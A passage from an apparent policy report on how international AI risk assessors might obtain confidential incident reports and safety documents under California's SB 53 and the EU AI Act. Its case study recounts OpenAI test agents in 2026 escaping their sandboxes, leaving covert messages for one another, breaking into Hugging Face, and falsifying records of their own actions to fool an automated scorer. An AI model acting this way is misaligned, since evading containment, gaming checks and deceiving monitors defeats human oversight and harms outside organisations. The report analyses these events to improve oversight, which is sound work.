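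The Legislature could make a report public, for instance by discussing it at a hearing, and assessors anywhere could then use it. The act exempts reports only from the Public Records Act, and requests for the Legislature's own records fall under a separate law with its own exemptions. But Cal OES can avoid disclosure by not sending the report, or by sending it only on condition that legislators keep it confidential. A report released during a political dispute might also be one that supported one side's argument, and therefore a poor guide to incidents in general.

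An assessor's simplest option may be to ask developers for these documents directly. SB 53 does not forbid a company from sharing its own incident reports or internal-use summaries, and some companies already publish accounts of incidents that they had no duty to report to California. An assessor could ask all the large developers for the same document, such as their latest internal-use summary, and publish a list of those that refused. Developers can't easily deny having a summary, but the assessor would not know whether they had any incident reports to share. The assessor also could not confirm that a developer's copy matches the version in the state's files unless Cal OES agreed to compare them.

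Developers have good reasons to refuse. As Hoefer notes, a candid report that explains what failed and what engineers knew would be as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. California's Attorney General sued OpenAI in November over cyberattacks by its agents, according to *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters story published by Lost Coast Outpost. The sharing clause also gives the Attorney General authority to pass on incident reports. Developers may well respond by writing shorter reports and not giving anyone copies.

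An academic could also read the files while working for Cal OES under contract. A contractor hired to help judge a biological risk, for example, might count as personnel with a need to know. But the office would almost certainly require secrecy, so a contractor who also advised the UN panel could not use the files there. The panel might benefit indirectly if the contractor knew which questions to ask developers, although a specific question can reveal confidential information. Researchers can also join the office, as Michael Chen, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, has done. Hiring them can improve the office's forms and its understanding of the research, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to read the files.

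Whistleblowers are a poor substitute for these confidential reports and summaries. The act protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, but not if they take the same information to an international assessor.

### Reporting to a federal agency instead

California could also receive fewer incident reports if developers start reporting elsewhere. SB 53 lets Cal OES designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules. The federal standards must be at least substantially equivalent to California's and intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, but they do not have to require developers to report anything to California.

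A developer that wants to use the alternative declares this to Cal OES. From then on, California treats the developer as complying with section 22757.13 to the extent that it meets the federal standards. The state might receive only the declaration. California would then have no reports of that developer's incidents to share under the sharing clause, and an assessor would have to approach a federal agency under federal confidentiality rules.

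Federal standards are at an early stage. In October 2026 a White House task force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then published voluntary practices. Hoefer explains that these cover "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company, and the agencies also want reports of near misses.

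For breakouts, this is much broader than California's definition. But an outsider's theft of a model's weights is not a control incident, so the document would probably not be equivalent for every kind of incident SB 53 covers. It also seems to lack a firm duty to report within a set time. Cal OES could designate more than one federal document, so a later, stricter one might fill these gaps.

Such a designation could help by making voluntary federal guidance enforceable against any developer that opted in, since under SB 53 a developer that chooses a designated federal standard and then fails to meet it violates California law. But California might not notice a failure, because it would no longer receive the reports.

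The option to report incidents to the federal government instead does not seem to affect internal-use summaries. It covers only section 22757.13, and the duty to send the summaries is in section 22757.12. Cal OES should therefore keep receiving them even if every developer reports its incidents federally.

### The November 2026 recommendations

Newsom's September order asked for advice on widening the definition of critical safety incidents to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those large developers had recently reported. The state released its recommendations on 18 November. According to Lost Coast Outpost, they would expand the reporting of AI safety incidents to government agencies and cut the deadline for critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. Developers would also have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, a key fact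 about their internal use of AI. Whistleblower protection would extend to contractors and former employees.

A wider definition of a reportable incident would help assessors much more than a faster deadline. Under the current definition, a 48-hour deadline would only speed up reports that developers rarely have to write. An assessor who publishes once a year can wait 15 days, but needs to know what the developer eventually found. GovAI proposes changes that address this: mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, independent investigations of the serious ones, and rules on which data developers must preserve. It also wants developers to share the lessons across the industry, which could give assessors access to some of the findings.

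The order also asked whether independent organisations should verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers must file. If verification covered the internal-use summaries, someone other than the developer would have to check them for the first time. The recommendations call for independent oversight, and the expert panel behind them suggested that the state consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose who examines them. Even if assessors could see only an auditor's conclusion, they would have better evidence than the developer's word.

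Neither the Governor of California's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), nor the CalMatters story mentions sharing reports with foreign governments or international bodies. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work quickly with the Legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law, and legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. A bill could add international assessors to the sharing clause in only a few words, but it would also have to specify whether they may publish what they read. It would need a separate provision for internal-use summaries, which the clause does not cover.

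## The EU's technical documentation and serious incident reports

The EU's AI Office receives much more detailed safety documents than Cal OES does. California asks for a short statement about each critical safety incident and for summaries of risk from internal use. Most developers of the leading models have promised to send the AI Office their test results, their reasons for each release and an analysis of what caused any serious incident. An international assessor could probably learn more from these files than from anything developers now publish. But EU law treats them as confidential by default, and the AI Act's one clause on sharing such information outside the EU covers only foreign regulators.

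### What providers must record

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested each model and what their evaluations found. Annex XI lists the minimum contents, which include the model's architecture and size, the main design choices in training, the origin of the data, and the computing power and energy used. The Commission may set methods for measuring computing power and energy so that it can compare and check providers' figures. These figures would be useful to an assessor writing about AI's energy use, since companies publish very few of them.

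Article 55 adds duties for providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the EU's category for the most capable models. Providers must evaluate these models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and assess and reduce the risks they find. They must also protect the models against theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

The Act covers all this in a few lines, and the details are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025). Most of the relevant providers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A provider that has not signed must show that it complies in some other adequate way, so its file may differ considerably. In May 2026, Christoph named Meta as the most prominent company outside the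 Code and noted that non-signatories can expect more requests for information (*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

### What signatories send without a request

A signatory gives the AI Office its full safety framework within five business days of confirming it. It must also send a Model Report by the time it places a model on the EU market, and it may redact the report only where national security law requires this. If the AI Office thinks the signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it first sends an interim version with its reasons for going ahead.

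The imaginary developer whose system card disclosed only that its model had stayed below a threshold for biological risk would have to supply most of the missing facts in its Model Report. It would have to explain how it ran and scored the pathogen study, how hard it tried to bring out the model's abilities, and how the results compared with any human baseline. It would also have to compare the risks with and without safeguards. The report would have to include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, along with any available report from outside evaluators that confidentiality agreements allow the developer to share.

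The Model Report also covers subjects on which assessors have very little evidence. The developer describes how it uses the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, including with the help of AI. The developer must also report developments that materially change the risks, such as a new training technique or a model whose written reasoning has become harder for people to follow. For its most capable models, it updates the report at least every six months unless an exception applies, such as when the model has not changed.

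Random samples make these reports more credible, because a company can't pick only favorable examples, and the AI Office can ask for more. But the company still designs most of the tests. It can also skip outside evaluation if it justifies this under the Code's conditions, and smaller companies may give less detail.

### Serious incidents

The European Union's *EU AI Act* (2024) defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system directly or indirectly causes any of four kinds of harm: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches and sets a deadline for each type of incident:

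| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model that copies out its own | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

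The deadline runs from the day the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The first report covers the dates, the victims, the chain of events, the model and the company's response. The company then updates it at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must analyse the root cause, including the model's inputs and outputs and any safeguards that failed, and describe related patterns that the company has noticed, such as near misses. California does not require developers to correct their first report.

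The two systems also cover different events. The theft of a leading model's weights by a spy would trigger a report under the Code, but not under SB 53 if no one was hurt. A model that deceived its developer to escape monitoring might trigger a report under SB 53, but not under the Code if it caused neither harm nor a security breach. The AI Office could still learn of the deception through an updated Model Report, because the company must revise that report when a near miss seriously undermines its case that the risks are acceptable.

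A company that has not signed the Code could argue that stolen weights alone are not a serious incident, because the Act's definition does not mention cybersecurity. The AI Office could reply that the theft is serious harm to property. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents did not settle the matter because, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30* notes, it covered only high-risk AI systems, which have a separate reporting duty under Article 73.

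Companies may also miss incidents, since other businesses build many of the products that use their models. The Code therefore has signatories check sources such as police and media reports and make it easier for users and other businesses to report problems. It also records the signatories' understanding that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This may encourage candour, but it would not stop a plaintiff in another country from using a report that became public.

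### What the AI Office has to ask for

Much of the most detailed material stays with the company until the AI Office requests it.

| Subject | What signatories send automatically | What the AI Office must request |
|---|---|---|
| Model | High-level description of its architecture, training method and data | Detailed architecture and the rest of the Annex XI documentation |
| Tests | Results, methods and at least five random samples per relevant evaluation | Larger samples and fuller descriptions |
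| Safeguards | What they are, and their limitations | Detailed description |
| Decision to release | Reasons, and the role of outsiders | Records of the process and key decisions |
| Incidents | First, intermediate and final reports | Other documents the company kept |

Signatories keep the technical documentation for ten years after a model reaches the market and incident records for at least five years. They may keep their records of key decisions in separate places and wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. A file that a company assembles a year later for a regulator who already has doubts is weaker evidence than one it wrote at the time.

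Under Article 91 of the EU AI Act, the Commission may request the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require and any other information it needs to assess whether the provider complies. Article 91(4) requires each request to state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for misleading answers. The AI Office therefore could not request a company's test logs just because the UN panel would find them useful. It would need its own question about the company's compliance, or a justified request from the scientific panel that the Act created to advise it.

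### Article 78, paragraph by paragraph

Article 78 of the EU AI Act governs what officials may do with a document once it reaches the AI Office. The Code confirms that Article 78 also covers everything signatories send voluntarily.

Paragraph 1 requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work. They must protect, among other things, trade secrets, including source code; inspections and investigations; public and national security; legal proceedings; and classified information. An official who wanted to show the UN panel a study of whether a model helps people grow a pathogen would have to consider at least the company's trade secrets and public security.

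Paragraph 2 requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, store it securely and delete it as soon as they no longer need it for its original purpose. The AI Office is therefore not a permanent archive. An assessor studying trends over several years might find that only the company still has an early test report, and the company may eventually destroy it too.

**Paragraph 3** covers information that national authorities exchange with each other or with the Commission. Its main rule requires consultation before an authority discloses sensitive information about high-risk systems that police, border or asylum authorities use. This has little bearing on a Model Report that a company sends directly to the Commission. But the paragraph also offers an example of how to control access to very sensitive files. When a police, border or asylum authority develops a system itself, the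 technical documentation stays on its premises, and only inspectors with security clearance may read it or a copy.

Paragraph 4 preserves authorities' rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders. If the AI Office found that a model was dangerous, this paragraph would help it warn other governments. But the paragraph does not give assessors a new right to information, and a warning need not include the evidence behind it.

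**Paragraph 5** allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information, "where necessary", with regulatory authorities of countries outside the EU. They must first conclude a confidentiality arrangement with the country that guarantees adequate protection, and the exchange must respect international and trade agreements.

### Whether an assessor could be a foreign regulator

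The UN panel almost certainly falls outside paragraph 5, because it neither regulates anyone nor belongs to a country. The United States voted against the panel's appointment and urged the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technology, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, but the panel has no power to do either. Article 2(4) of the Act mentions international organisations separately from the public authorities of third countries, so the legislators could also have named such organisations in paragraph 5, but they left them out.

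In California, the panel's lawyer could at least argue that officials may share anything the law does not forbid them to share. That argument is much weaker in the EU, because paragraph 1 imposes a general duty of confidentiality and officials need some other legal basis to share information with a recipient paragraph 5 does not cover.

The secretariat of the *International AI Safety Report* has a slightly better case, because the UK AI Security Institute, which helps to run it, is a government body in a third country. The institute tests models but does not license or punish developers, so on an ordinary reading it is not a regulatory authority. A broader reading could include public bodies whose technical work supports regulation, which would suit the purpose of cooperation between governments, as many countries have no dedicated AI regulator. Even then, the institute would receive the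 files for its official work and under a promise of confidentiality, so it probably could not pass them to the report's international team of writers, and certainly could not let the writers publish them.

Other governments' AI institutes would depend on their own countries' laws. An institute that can investigate developers or demand documents from them could plausibly count as a regulatory authority, while one that tests models only by agreement with developers probably could not. A foreign regulator might also receive a file and ask its country's AI institute to analyse it, if the arrangement with the EU allowed this.

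All of these routes depend on a confidentiality arrangement. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) does not mention one with any non-EU country, although the Commission might well announce one elsewhere. The international network of AI institutes is not a substitute, because the shared approaches to evaluation and documentation that Christoph notes its members are developing do not oblige them to keep information confidential.

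Asking the companies directly may again be easier. Article 78 restricts officials, so a company can still share its own Model Report, except for material that belongs to someone else or that another law protects. An assessor could ask every signatory for the same part of its report, such as the comparison of risks with and without safeguards. The answers would be easier to compare than system cards, because the Code specifies what each company must write.

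### Professional secrecy, trade secrets and public access

Officials would still have a duty of secrecy even if the EU repealed Article 78. Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids EU officials and members of EU committees to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, particularly information about companies. The duty continues after they leave their posts. An AI Office employee who joined the staff of an international assessor could therefore use their general expertise there, but could not disclose what a particular Model Report contained.

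Article 78(1) refers to the exceptions in Article 5 of the EU's Trade Secrets Directive, which protect people who disclose a secret in exercising their freedom of expression or to reveal wrongdoing in the public interest. A journalist or whistleblower might use these exceptions as a defence after publishing a document, but they do not entitle an assessor to receive one.

Gauci's *Secrecy Without Oversight* argues that Article 78 lets companies obstruct even regulators by claiming trade secrecy. This seems too strong for general-purpose models, since the Commission can fine providers that refuse its requests and the Code requires unredacted Model Reports. Gauci also attributes to Article 78 a phrase about not hindering enforcement that the article does not contain. But he usefully distinguishes showing a secret to a regulator from publishing it, and he suggests secure facilities where experts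 could examine sensitive material.

He also cites a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice on a credit-scoring company that had refused to explain an automated decision to the person it concerned. The court held that the company could not refuse just by invoking trade secrets, and that an authority or court had to weigh the interests case by case. The judgment would be of limited help to an assessor, because the person in that case had a right of access under data protection law, and the UN panel has no comparable right for a court to weigh against secrecy.

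Assessors could instead request access under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law, which covers documents the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. EU citizens and residents have a right to apply, so the UN panel's European members could do so even if the panel itself had no right to an answer.

The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. It must also refuse if disclosure would undermine commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. If only part of the document needs protection, the Commission should release the rest.

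A request for the pathogen study could get three different answers. The laboratory steps would remain secret on grounds of public security, however much scientists wanted to read them. The company's training methods would probably remain secret too, though the applicant could argue that the public interest in releasing them was more important. The applicant would have the best chance of getting the overall test scores, since a competitor would gain little from learning how much the model had helped the volunteers. Even for the scores, the applicant would need a more specific argument than the general value of transparency, such as the need to decide whether hospitals and laboratories should prepare for a new threat.

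The Commission might also try to withhold the whole file. In competition cases, EU courts have let it presume that disclosing an investigation file would cause harm, without examining each document, and it could argue for a similar presumption here. Litigation over this could last longer than the UN panel's annual cycle. A successful request would still be useful to an assessor, who could cite the document because anything released under the regulation is available to everyone. The regulation does not provide for showing a document to one reader in confidence.

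### The EU's own scientific panel

The AI Act also created a scientific panel that can see some of the evidence. The European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced the panel's 60 independent experts on 1 June. They advise the AI Office and national authorities on enforcement, particularly for general-purpose AI models. A majority can also issue a "qualified alert" about a model's risks, after which the AI Office must decide whether to use its powers.

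The panel's members cannot simply browse the AI Office's files. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) describes how they may obtain a provider's documents:

1. The member leading a task, called the rapporteur, gets permission from at least a third of the panel, or 20 of the 60 members.
2. The rapporteur asks the AI Office for help, explaining why the task is impossible without the information and why a smaller request would not do.
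3. The AI Office decides within two weeks of a complete request, taking trade secrets into account.
4. If it agrees, the Commission can request the documents from the provider.
5. The rapporteur promises to use them only for the stated purpose and describes how the team will keep them confidential. The office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.
6. The rapporteur and the task's contributors, normally two, read the documents through a secure system for a limited time.

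This procedure would normally give three people access to documents that the Commission requests on the panel's behalf. The regulation gives panel members no general right to read the Model Reports and incident reports that the AI Office already holds. The Commission can separately appoint panel members to evaluate a model, and they might then work with the model itself.

Yoshua Bengio, who leads the two main international assessments, already serves on both the EU and UN panels, according to the European Commission's list of members and the United Nations' *Panel Members*. He could in principle read a company's confidential documents for the EU while assessing the same company's models for the UN.

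The rules do not seem to forbid members of the EU's scientific panel from also advising an international body. They do forbid members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence, which would exclude the UN panel's members from Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked candidates to declare any recent work on a scientific advisory body with voting rights, but did not treat such work as a reason to reject them.

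Members, however, must keep what they learn within the EU panel. They sign a declaration of confidentiality, must comply with Article 339 and face dismissal if they break the rules. They may not take instructions from anyone in this work, so the UN panel could not send its co-chair to collect a document. If Bengio read a Model Report as a rapporteur, he could not quote it to his UN colleagues or use it to correct a draft. He might have to stay out of a discussion, because even an unexplained objection could reveal something. Dual membership could thus make experts less useful to the international assessor on the subjects they know best.

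The panel's publications offer a better route. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, except where this would reveal trade secrets, other confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. Assessors could therefore cite an expert opinion based on confidential test results. The panel can also hold hearings with companies and other outsiders if at least three members ask for one, and the conclusions must be public.

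On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting on subjects that international assessors need to understand: incidents in which developers lost control of models, how well people can monitor models, and AI that improves itself. The duty to publish conclusions applies to hearings, not to ordinary meetings. If the panel held a hearing on the same subjects, assessors everywhere could read the conclusions.

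### Powers and compliance dialogues

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask providers to cooperate. Since then, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation and require companies to reduce risks. In serious cases it can request that a company restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As with the training summaries, providers of older models generally have until August 2027 to comply.

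The AI Office's power to evaluate models may be its most valuable one for an international assessor. Christoph explains that the office can appoint independent experts and request access to a model, including its source code. The results would then come from someone other than the developer, which is rare in this field. Article 78's confidentiality rules would still apply to them, but the Commission could find it easier to publish its own short finding than a company's full report.

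The European Commission calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice" and says the AI Office will continue them and, if anything, hold more. It may use formal powers if dialogue is not enough.

Christoph gives a practical reason for this caution. The unit that supervises the most capable models is small, and few independent experts are qualified to evaluate those models. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Commission had more staff to enforce its law on large online platforms, and it moved faster there, opening formal proceedings against X within months.

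Dialogue can also produce better information than a formal demand. An engineer may explain a failed test more openly in a conversation than in a letter that lawyers have checked, and officials can ask follow-up questions immediately. But a conversation may leave only an official's notes, while a formal request leaves a record of a dated question, a stated purpose and an answer for which the company is responsible.

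The Code limits this problem, because signatories have to send Model Reports and incident reports whether or not a dialogue takes place. The problem is greater for documents that the AI Office receives only on request. If officials rely on an oral explanation of a model's architecture or of a disputed release decision, the office may never obtain the detailed records. If a company strengthens a safeguard after a call with the office, the only written record outside the company might be a line in the changelog of its next Model Report.

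## One incident under several laws: the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for the public. The intrusion was an early test of the incident-reporting rules in California and the EU. Much was publicly known about it by the end of the year, but very little of that information had come out because of reporting laws.

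### From the first warning signs to disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It launched tens of thousands of agents, which are copies of a model that act on their own, and switched off the filters that normally stop them from carrying out cyberattacks. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computing environment without internet access. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents got round these limits. Most ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use.

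In May, agents in training began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not understand its significance. OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents were exchanging messages again, and on 11 July they broke into Hugging Face. From 13 July they targeted OpenAI's internal systems.

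Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. Its staff gave more detail at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. On 26 August it published a 37-page technical report, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On the same day, two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, published a separate analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

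The account of the incident changed over time. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI explained in July that the models were looking for the answers to their test. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI also called its unreleased model "pre-release" in July, which suggests a future product, but in August it described the main model as internal-only. Both details matter legally, because California's definition depends partly on deception and the EU's rules depend partly on whether a model is on the market.

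### California's four categories

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident to the facts known in July. They found that three of the four categories require harm that had not occurred.

Because nobody died or was injured, the intrusion does not fall under the categories for unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control, although "loss of control" is the plainest description of what happened. Nothing published about the intrusion suggests casualties or damage close to the threshold for a catastrophic risk.

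That leaves deception, the only category that doesn't require harm. Arnold and Llerena thought each part of its test was uncertain: whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, whether the exception for evaluations applied, and whether the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk.

In July they could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, but there is now better evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that at least 20% of the agents they studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the records contained some falsified entries. These falsifications were small tests, and the agents' stated aim was always to trick the automated scorer, never a person. OpenAI could therefore argue that its agents deceived a scorer but did not interfere with its controls or monitoring. That argument is not very convincing,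 because a false record can also mislead a security team.

The exception for evaluations probably doesn't help OpenAI either, because the company designed the test to measure hacking skills, not to elicit deception. KQED, however, treats the law as excluding this kind of test.

The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena point out that most improvements in a model's abilities increase the possible consequences of its actions, and that this incident was still far from the mass casualties or huge losses the law is meant to address. But OpenAI now calls the incident a "warning shot" and evidence that agents can take dangerous actions no human directed. The intrusion probably still falls outside the definition, though it is a closer case than it seemed in July.

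The timing shows a flaw in the deception category. OpenAI's 15-day deadline under SB 53 would have fallen in early August, but the outside investigators agreed terms with OpenAI only on 29 July, and they needed three visits and more than a thousand agent records to describe the deception. Arnold and Llerena object that the law makes a developer establish facts before it has to report, even though reports are meant to bring out such facts.

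California's officials took a firmer view. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of Cal OES, testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Neither of the detailed August reports had appeared by then. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, complained that it was unclear whether any company was complying with SB 53. An international assessor would have the same difficulty, because when no incident is public, the assessor can't tell whether companies avoided incidents through care or luck, or had incidents and didn't disclose them.

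Cal OES later told Mission Local that the act "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is reasonable for ordinary crime, such as the theft of a payroll database, but it suits this case poorly because the developer's own models were the intruders. The state could require developers to report such events without requiring them to report ordinary data breaches. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of stolen models and loss of control even when nobody is harmed, and of other events that are unexpected or reveal dangerous abilities or security failures.

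OpenAI's leaders have also called for a stronger SB 53, although they had opposed the stricter SB 1047. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the intrusion. The Governor's office replied that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats evolve, and the state's November recommendations would widen the law's reporting rules. Assessors can judge any amendment by whether it would have required OpenAI to describe the May warning signs as well as the July intrusion.

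### What the EU received

OpenAI told the EU about the intrusion. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, recalls that the company had reported the Hugging Face hack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) say the same in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, published in the legal journal Lawfare, but they cite a newsletter that may have relied on Euractiv's original story, so the two accounts may not be independent. Still, nothing in the coverage contradicts them, and an assessor could reasonably treat the notification as established. Its date and contents are not public, and it is unclear whether OpenAI thought the law required it.

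Press reports are much less consistent about OpenAI's other incidents. In one, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to pass messages, making roughly 18,000 posts. Euractiv writes that OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, which relays a Reuters story, says a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report but refused to say when OpenAI sent it. A late filing does not easily explain the conflict, because The Next Web's article appears to be the earlier of the two. It describes a disclosure framework as still to come, and OpenAI published that framework on 16 September, two days before Euractiv's article.

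The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that it had received no formal report of a third incident. Independent researchers had found that OpenAI agents targeted RubyGems, a public software registry, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm an attempt to exploit security flaws. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" quite narrowly. If so, the AI Office would have records of the worst events but few of the smaller ones that came before, even though smaller events were the warning signs for the Hugging Face intrusion.

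On 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how developers stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Separate requests about copyright went to more than 30 companies. Virkkunen did not name the recipients of the safety questions, but said some developers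 had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. According to a summary of that story in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Constantin's outlet had not verified this, and Virkkunen's October speeches did not name the companies, so the claim that the documents were insufficient rests on one news report. If the report is right, it is a useful warning to assessors, who depend on voluntary documents and cannot formally demand more when these are insufficient.

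Article 78 makes the companies' answers confidential, so they will be much harder to obtain than the questions. An assessor can learn from Virkkunen that the AI Office asked whether models run in environments they cannot escape, but not what OpenAI replied.

### Whether the AI Act reaches unreleased models

OpenAI's notification does not prove that the AI Act required one, since a company may report an event as a precaution. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably fell outside the reporting duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, while the duty to report serious incidents applies to providers of models already on the market. OpenAI was running an internal test, and the model mainly responsible had never been on the market.

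Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The strongest evidence that it was reportable is that GPT-5.6 Sol was involved. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol is a released product, available in Europe, so its provider has to report serious incidents. Sol accounted for only about 5% of the agents involved, by Wijk and colleagues' estimate, but OpenAI acknowledges that Sol agents copied some private evaluation data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

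One could also argue that Article 2(8) exempts the test but not the break-in, since attacking another company was never part of the test. The article does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, although that phrase does not clearly describe a test that OpenAI meant to confine to a sandbox. Even if the exemption does not apply, the AI Office would have to show that the harm was serious enough to meet the Act's definition.

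The case for a duty to report July's intrusion seems slightly stronger than the case against it, but much of it depends on the fact that OpenAI happened to test a released model alongside an unreleased one. If the unreleased model had acted alone, Küsters would probably be right, and a developer could keep a similar break-in from the AI Office without violating the Act. He wants the Commission to clarify, in the Code of Practice or in guidance, how developers should report pre-release incidents. Without that, assessors should expect the EU's files to be weakest on the newest models, which developers tend to test with the fewest safeguards.

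### Six days inside OpenAI

The best outside evidence about the intrusion came from an agreement between OpenAI and the three investigators. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free model use for the analysis. They planned to spend two days on OpenAI's premises, but the company invited them back twice, and they spent six days there in total.

OpenAI gave them about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from the message board. They also spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, and they had no access to the research model that had done most of the hacking.

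To check the selection, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agents that had written them. They estimated that the agents in their records were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many individual records had gaps. An assessor can therefore put some weight on their main figures: roughly 1,200 agents used the board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

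OpenAI set the investigation period as the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data dated from 7 July or later. The investigation period excluded the first messages and internet access in May, and the week in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems.

The agreement listed seven questions. They covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation between agents, and whether the benchmark itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators agreed not to examine:

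- whether the incident was part of a broader pattern
- whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances
- how the behaviour arose in training and how to correct it
- how well OpenAI's safeguards worked
- how far the security breach extended
- how well OpenAI investigated the incident and planned its repairs

These exclusions matter because OpenAI makes reassuring claims about several of the same subjects. OpenAI reports that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, and that the protections in its public products can make such behaviour over 100 times less likely. The outside investigators did not check either claim, though both may well be true. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Mission Local that the investigators did a good job but had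 little to say about OpenAI's organisational failures.

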